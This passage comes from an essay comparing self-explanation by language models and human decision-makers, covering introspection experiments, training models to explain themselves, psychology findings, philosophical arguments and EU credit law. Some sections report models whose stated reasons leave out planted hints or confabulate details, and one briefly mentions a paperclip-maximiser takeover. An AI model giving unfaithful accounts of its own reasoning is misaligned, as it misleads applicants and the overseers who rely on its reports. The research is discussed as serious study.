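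Even a successful report may be partly made up. Opus 4.1 also said that the inserted concept was overly intense and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could verify that the model had detected the concept and named it correctly, but not these details, which the wording of the question may have prompted.

### What an outsider could work out

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that experiments like these don't establish introspection in a strong sense. They say this requires privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. It also requires second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own states, for instance that it produced an answer by guessing.

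Some earlier experiments seem to fail the condition of privileged access. In one, researchers gave a language model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", sorted them into two groups according to the model's own activations, and asked it to predict the group of a new sentence. The model did better than chance, but this may not show knowledge of its activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that could use only the words of each sentence, and it did at least as well. When they changed the groups so that they no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the larger group.

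Lindsey's experiment meets this condition, because the model cannot learn from the text which concept has been inserted into its activations. But Singh and colleagues point out that each insertion puts the model in an unusual state. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without altering its activations directly. The four open-weight models they tested often reported an insertion in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. These false alarms suggest that the models detected something odd without recognising an intervention.

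Lederman and Mahowald (2026) separately argue that models can detect an insertion without knowing its content. This is a more direct challenge to Lindsey's result, which required Opus 4.1 to name the concept. A general ability to detect odd states could not explain why Opus 4.1 connected capital letters with shouting. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those models may do something the open-weight ones can't.

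It is harder to say what would satisfy the condition of second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a measurement exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very reliable, and its output would depend on the internal state, but few people would call this self-awareness. They conclude that researchers need evidence about the mechanism behind a report as well as its accuracy.

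In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed a demanding test of privileged access. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a model's report about itself must be more reliable than anything a third party could find out with the same amount of computation or less. Some apparent successes fail this test. Geiping (2026) reports in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that other work by Song and colleagues found that language models had no privileged access to their own understanding of language.

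Binder and colleagues reported a more favourable result in 2024. After training, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model that had the same information about it. They note that the model might do this by simulating itself, working out its answer to the imagined question and reporting that answer. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but not as second-order computation. The distinction may not matter much to the loan applicant, since a correct prediction of the model's decision at a lower level of debt would be useful to her either way.

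Singh and colleagues criticize the idea that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states, much like the internal monitor that some philosophers attribute to people. Carruthers denies that people have such a monitor for their beliefs and decisions. If he is right, a model without one would not differ from people in this respect.

### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training gives a model plenty of examples of people explaining themselves but no feedback on whether its own explanations are true. Several groups have tried to supply this feedback. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat a self-description as faithful if it is consistent with the model's behaviour. For example, if a model says it would refuse one request but not another, researchers can give it both and check whether it does as it said. Pres, Li and colleagues note that training can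 produce this consistency either by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to match it.

Li and colleagues trained models to describe internal computations and found that models learn to explain their own better than those of other models. Geiping explains that the training examples came from interpretability tools applied to a fixed copy of a model. In two of the three tasks, the explaining model's input included the activation it had to describe, which makes the method partly similar to a natural language autoencoder.

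Training a model to explain itself may also change how it behaves. If the training explanations are based on a fixed copy of the model, the trained model could then describe its earlier behaviour instead of its current behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect by training an eight-billion-weight Qwen model to say how its answer would change if someone removed part of the input, such as a hint. The correct explanations in the training data came from the model's behaviour before training.

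Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B either way. If the trained model copied its explanation from the training data, it would wrongly report that removing the hint changes its answer. When the two models' behaviour differed like this, the trained model's explanations matched its own behaviour 79 per cent of the time for exam hints, 82 per cent for moral judgments of people's stories, and 63 per cent for refusals of requests.

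This happened only when the training also discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Otherwise, the explanations described the original model more accurately than the new one. Guo and colleagues suspect that the explanations in the training data have to stay roughly true of the model as it changes, though one of their experiments suggests that this is not the full explanation.

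They also looked for a shared mechanism by copying activations from one question to another at many points in the network. Changes that had a large effect on the model's answer also tended to have a large effect on its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the version trained without restraint. Singh and colleagues say accuracy can't provide this kind of evidence. However, the result shows shared processing, not necessarily a representation of the model's own state.

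In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained Qwen models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One was Gregor Samsa, who had to choose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other features. The researchers gave each character a random weight for each feature and trained the models only on the characters' choices, without telling them the weights. In a separate conversation, they asked each model for the weights and compared its answer with the weights they inferred from its choices.

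The largest model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' true preferences, but its reported weights correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights it was actually using. These figures later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models also learned to choose well but never learned to describe the preferences accurately. Because the weights were random, the largest model could not have produced its accurate reports from common sense about washing machines.

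Atkinson and colleagues found that by the time the model's reports were accurate, what it had learned about preferences was in earlier layers. They suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words could then use this information. A medium-sized model that normally reported badly gave markedly better reports when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

The researchers then compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices for the same character, but only one described its choices accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means they are proportional. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the models that described their choices accurately and 0.08 for the others.

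This measure could help where nobody can check a report against behaviour, since it doesn't require anyone to read the report. So far it has worked in a narrow setting. All the accurate models also started from the same late stage of training, and all the inaccurate ones from the same early stage, so it is unclear whether the measure would work for models with other training histories.

The other October paper, by Geiping, avoids the dispute about introspection by asking models questions about their internal workings that have definite answers. Many language models contain groups of sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few to process each piece of text. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert the router ranked highest for the word "cat" at layer 17. One model has 256 possible answers, and the text itself doesn't reveal the right one. Geiping found that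 models could learn to answer such questions without getting worse at other tasks. So a model can learn to report some of its internal workings, but an applicant the model refused would not learn the reason from an expert's number.

### People and models on similar tests

The planted hints resemble the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, because in both cases researchers knew about an influence that the explanation left out. The evidence is stronger for models, because researchers can run the same question with and without the hint, whereas nobody could show which of the 52 shoppers had chosen by position. But interviewers asked the shoppers directly about position and the shoppers denied its influence, while researchers usually just check whether the hint appears in a model's reasoning. Hints also often appear in the chain of thought but not in the final answer.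 This is closer to the behavior of people in the choice-blindness experiments who noticed a swap and didn't mention it than to confabulation.

It is harder to compare the model with a person on the sum of 36 and 59, because the model looks worse partly as a result of researchers being able to check its report. They have a partial record of the model's mechanism, and it conflicts with the report. Nobody has a comparable record for a person who does the sum in her head and says that she carried the 1. She may have done that, or she may have estimated the total and remembered that the sum of 6 and 9 ends in 5.

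One of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked about it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey inserted the concept of bread into its activations at a point before the word appeared, it answered that the word was intentional. People who explained a swapped photograph likewise accepted a choice they had not made. However, the experimenters changed only what those people saw, while Lindsey changed the internal record that the model seems to have used to recognise its own output. The model's task was also easier, because "bread" did not fit the conversation, while a swapped photograph still showed a face, as expected.

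The closest match is between the washing machine task and the experiment in which Morris and colleagues asked people to choose homes. In each case, researchers compared the weights they inferred from many choices with the weights reported. The average correlation was 0.80 or more for people choosing homes and 0.83 for the largest model late in its training. The tasks may not have been equally hard, because people could report a preference they had held for years, while the model had to describe a fictitious character's random preferences, which it had learned only from examples of that character's choices.

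## Should machines have to explain themselves better than people do?

Suppose the bank with the trained model switches to a language model, which writes the refused applicant a sentence about her debts. The loan officer at the other bank has told her much the same thing. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how well human decision-makers explain themselves. The argument goes roughly like this:

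1. People who make decisions are opaque. They are often wrong about what caused a decision, and may make up their reasons afterwards.
2. Other people nevertheless accept those reasons as enough.
3. A machine can offer an explanation that is at least as good.
4. What is enough from a person is enough from a machine that does the same job.

So a machine that explains itself as well as a person does shouldn't have to do better.

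Zerilli and colleagues still want machines to explain themselves. They think these explanations should resemble the ones people give each other, which cite something like beliefs and desires, rather than describe the system's "architectural innards". They accept that algorithms can be biased, but point out that people can be too. They compare compulsory software updates to the continuing education required of many professionals.

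The experiments on stockings and swapped photographs support the claim that people are opaque, though people choosing homes knew a good deal about how they had chosen. But an applicant may accept an officer's reasons because she can't get anything better, rather than because they are enough. A bank can't rerun an officer's decision the way it can rerun a model. The officer also has a right to privacy, which a model lacks, and it would protect him from very intrusive questions about his religious views or his state of mind. If people settle for reasons only because they can't get more from each other, that habit is a poor guide to what they should ask of a machine.

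### When a reason is the wrong kind of answer

Sometimes a reason isn't enough, whether a person or a machine gives it. Suppose a software update swaps two columns in the bank's data, so that the model reads the applicant's age, 41, as her number of late payments. "It believed that she had paid late 41 times" briefly explains the error in terms of beliefs, and would even help someone predict the model's other mistakes. But an engineer has to find the swapped columns to repair the fault. Investigators of a crash involving a self-driving car may likewise need to know which part failed, regardless of the software's goal.

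A different problem arises when there was no action to give a reason for. If the officer's hand jerks and clicks Reject, his views on debt are irrelevant, and a doctor could explain more than he could. It may be unclear whether any of a model's outputs are actions in this sense, because whether a model has reasons at all is an open question.

Zerilli and colleagues answer both cases fairly well. They argue that people already apply the same rule to each other, asking for reasons when things are working normally and for a mechanism when something has gone wrong. In later work, Zerilli agreed that a malfunctioning system needs a deeper explanation. But the applicant can't tell from one letter whether the model is malfunctioning. A letter that cites "late payments" looks sensible unless she knows that she has always paid on time. Someone at the bank therefore has to be able to examine the mechanism,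 even if the letter contains only reasons.

### Keeping to one's reasons

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, the philosopher Uwe Peters (2022) denies that a machine's explanation is as good as a person's. He argues, much as Moran does, that someone who gives a reason also commits himself to acting on it. Peters adds that because people criticise inconsistency, the officer will tend to make his later decisions match the reason he gave. The debt ratio may therefore become a cause of those decisions even if it did not cause the first one.

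Some of Peters's evidence comes from later work on choice blindness. Participants who had defended the face they hadn't chosen went on to pick it when they chose between the same two faces again. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement, then told some of them that they had endorsed the opposite view. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for an opinion they had never expressed. The new opinion was often still there a week later, especially among those who had justified it.

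Explaining a model with a method such as LIME does not change the model. In one of Peters's examples, which resembles Rudin's point about COMPAS, an explanation program cites age when the model actually uses ethnicity. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a person who gave the same explanation might start paying attention to age. Peters therefore worries that explanations phrased as human reasons will mislead people, who usually assume that whoever gives a reason will try to act consistently with it.

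The face experiments show that people can stick to a reason that began as a mistake. Sticking to it makes them more predictable but doesn't make their original explanation true. The woman wants to know why she was refused, so the officer's new consistency would help later applicants more than it would help her.

Peters also infers that people mostly act consistently with the reasons they give, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. This is weak evidence in lending, because applicants don't see each other's files. Researchers found the midday dip in loan approvals by analysing thousands of decisions, not through complaints. Peters claims only that people's explanations are sometimes better, particularly in fields such as medicine and law, where colleagues check each other's decisions. Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later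 decisions.

Defenders of the model might add that a network with fixed weights gives the same application the same score at any hour, with no need for self-control. This consistency is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores are based on the reason given in the model's letters.

Peters also argues in favour of human experts that their hunches may rest on good reasons they have forgotten. An officer may have learned consciously why unsteady work makes default more likely, then practised until he judged it without thinking. A network finds its correlations without ever weighing reasons. But Peters accepts that people absorb prejudices in the same way, and the officer cannot reliably tell whether a hunch came from training or from prejudice.

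### A model trained to act on its stated reasons

Peters says explanation systems cannot "currently" change the decisions they explain, but his argument concerns a decision-making model with a separate program to explain it. A language model can do both jobs, and, as Pres, Li and colleagues noted, training can make its behaviour fit its description of itself. If a bank's model often writes that it refuses applicants because their debts are above 40 per cent of income, engineers could test it on copies of each application with lower debts or a different religion, and adjust its weights whenever its decisions didn't fit the stated reason. If the training worked, the model's stated reasons would come to describe what drives its later decisions.

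Most of Peters's contrast would then disappear. We would have to measure whether the officer or the model keeps to its reasons more closely, and the model might well do better. Peters thinks that this kind of control would defeat the purpose of using a complex model, because a simple rule that determined every decision could replace the model. That may be true if the bank works only from a table of incomes and debts. It is less convincing for applications in plain English, since applying a rule against lending to people with unsteady work still requires a person or a model to judge from a letter whether the work is steady.

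The correction would still happen differently. The officer remembers what he told the woman, and a colleague can remind him of it the next day. Once the model is trained, an explanation it generates for her won't affect its next decision unless the bank stores the explanation and feeds it back in, so the commitment would be the bank's. That might be enough for her if the bank checks whether the model's decisions match its letters and takes responsibility when they don't.

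### Unfamiliar ways of going wrong

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this makes them equally acceptable as decision-makers. Hill's concern is what the hidden processes might lead to. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so they are opaque in much the same way, and people have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems, by contrast, change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes.

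Hill's extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips. Some writers on AI fear this could happen, and no human official would choose it. A plausible explanation would be no comfort if it disguised a process like that. Hill's more ordinary example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but a machine may be racist in new ways that are harder to detect.

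Hill would be just as unwilling to trust a new kind of human whose mind was equally varied and indifferent to other people's welfare, so this isn't a prejudice against machines as such. Hill thinks the relevant difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI and long observation had shown it to be as predictable as a person.

One answer is that familiar faults can still do great harm. An officer who turns people down because of their religion is predictable, but the people he refuses still don't get their loans. A better answer is that Hill's concern is about what a machine will do, and testing may reveal this better than explanations would. The bank can run 100,000 invented applications through its model before the model decides a real one, which it could never ask of an officer. But tests cover only what the testers vary, so a bank that tested only for religion would miss a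 model that favours a formal tone. This is a good reason for the bank or a regulator to inspect an unfamiliar model more closely than they would an officer. It is a weaker reason to put more in the applicant's letter, because a new kind of discrimination is unlikely to show up in a single case.

### Do people understand human experts?

People may also be more comfortable with human decision-makers because they think they understand them. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, Emma Young (2022) describes experiments on this by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Online participants read one of three scenarios, in which a human expert or an algorithm judged whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a scan showed disease, or whom to hire based on a video interview. They then rated how well they understood how the decision would be made. In all three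 scenarios, participants who read about a human expert gave higher ratings than those who read about an algorithm.

Before rating their understanding, another group had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would decide. The same technique made people less sure they understood zippers. Ratings fell for both, but further for the human expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared. The larger drop is not very strong evidence by itself, because ratings for the expert started higher and had further to fall.

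Two more experiments support the idea that people assume an expert thinks as they do. When participants were told that non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, they felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. When participants thought about how they differed from a radiologist, they felt they understood the radiologist less well. Thinking about how they differed from an algorithm did not have this effect.

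Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that demanding more transparency from algorithms that are more accurate than people may be impractical and perhaps harmful to society. Young replies that evidence from each field is needed to show that algorithms are more accurate there, and that people may trust a judge because of the judge's long and competitive career, not because they think they know how judges reason.

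The experiments probably explain part of the double standard. They also discredit one defence of it, that people can see how an officer decides but not how a model does. But participants rated how well they thought they understood a decision, not how much explanation they would demand. Peters and Hill could both be right even if everyone overestimates how well they understand judges, because their arguments don't depend on people's sense of understanding. Someone persuaded by Bonezzi and colleagues could also conclude that people should demand more explanation from human experts, rather than less from machines.

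### What the law asks for

European law treats some automated decisions differently from human ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the outcome. Other articles entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

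The CJEU has read these rules broadly. In December 2023 it held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025 it required companies to describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, in a case that began with a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the operator turned the customer down after an automated credit check even though her score was good. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. A company that wants to withhold details as trade secrets must submit them to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied this ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks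 to supply the information.

A newer rule, which comes from an EU directive, applies to consumer credit. La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) tells French readers that since 20 November 2026 a borrower refused after an automated analysis can ask for an explanation and a human review. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that this right applies whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a bank can't avoid it by having an officer make the final decision.

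Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, goes further in some ways. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. But the right exists only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little for borrowers.

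It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the Act began to apply generally in August 2026. A law passed in July kept that date but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The law's text (Council of the EU, 2026) leaves Article 86 unchanged but also postpones the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today might therefore have to argue that a system can count as high-risk before those rules apply.

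### The reasons that judges and officials give

Human decision-makers also have legal duties to explain themselves, and these duties tend to be heavier for those with public power. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. The European Court of Human Rights treats reasoned judgments as part of a fair trial, though a court need not answer every argument in detail.

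A judge mostly has to give a justification. An appeal court reads the written judgment and asks whether the law and the evidence support the result. It doesn't normally try to find out how the judge actually reached the decision, or whether the judge would have decided differently at another time of day. The CJEU, by contrast, asks companies for the procedure they actually applied, which is closer to a causal explanation. In that respect the law requires more of a credit-scoring system than of a judge.

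The legal system makes up for this with public hearings, appeals and the power to disqualify a judge who appears biased. Peters reports a related argument from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure that such institutions can compensate for the limits of individual minds, and that algorithms lack an equivalent. This is a good reason to accept a less complete explanation from a judge of what caused a judgment, but a much weaker reason to do so for a loan officer who decides alone, with no public hearing and perhaps no colleague who will ever read the file.

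### What each bank owes the applicant

If both banks were in the EU, the woman would have more rights against the one that used a model. That bank would have to tell her which of her data the model used and how. It could meet much of this duty by telling her, if it was true, that the model would have approved her with debts at 38 per cent of her income. She could also ask for a person to review the decision. If the other bank's officer worked without any automated assessment, neither the GDPR's rules on automated decisions nor the new right for borrowers would apply to his refusal. American rules would require both banks to give specific reasons.

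The right to a human review puts the model's decision before someone whose own explanations may be unreliable. A reviewer who sees the refusal first might find reasons for it as easily as people found reasons for preferring a photograph they had rejected. The bank could reduce this risk by having the reviewer decide from the file before learning the model's decision.

The bank may also be unable to explain the model. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence needed to do so. A bank that buys its scores from an agency may see only the score itself. The agency could run the application through its model again, which nobody can do with a loan officer's judgment, so it would be a mistake to excuse the bank on the ground that loan officers can't fully explain themselves either.

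It therefore seems reasonable to expect a better causal explanation from the bank with the model, mainly because it can get one easily. It only has to rerun her application without the sentence about her religion, which doesn't require a map of the network. The other bank can't run that test on her refusal. It can ask the officer for his reasons, compare them with his next hundred decisions, and slip in some invented applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. If he refuses more of the invented applicants who share her religion, she still won't know why he refused her, but she will have good grounds to ask for another officer.
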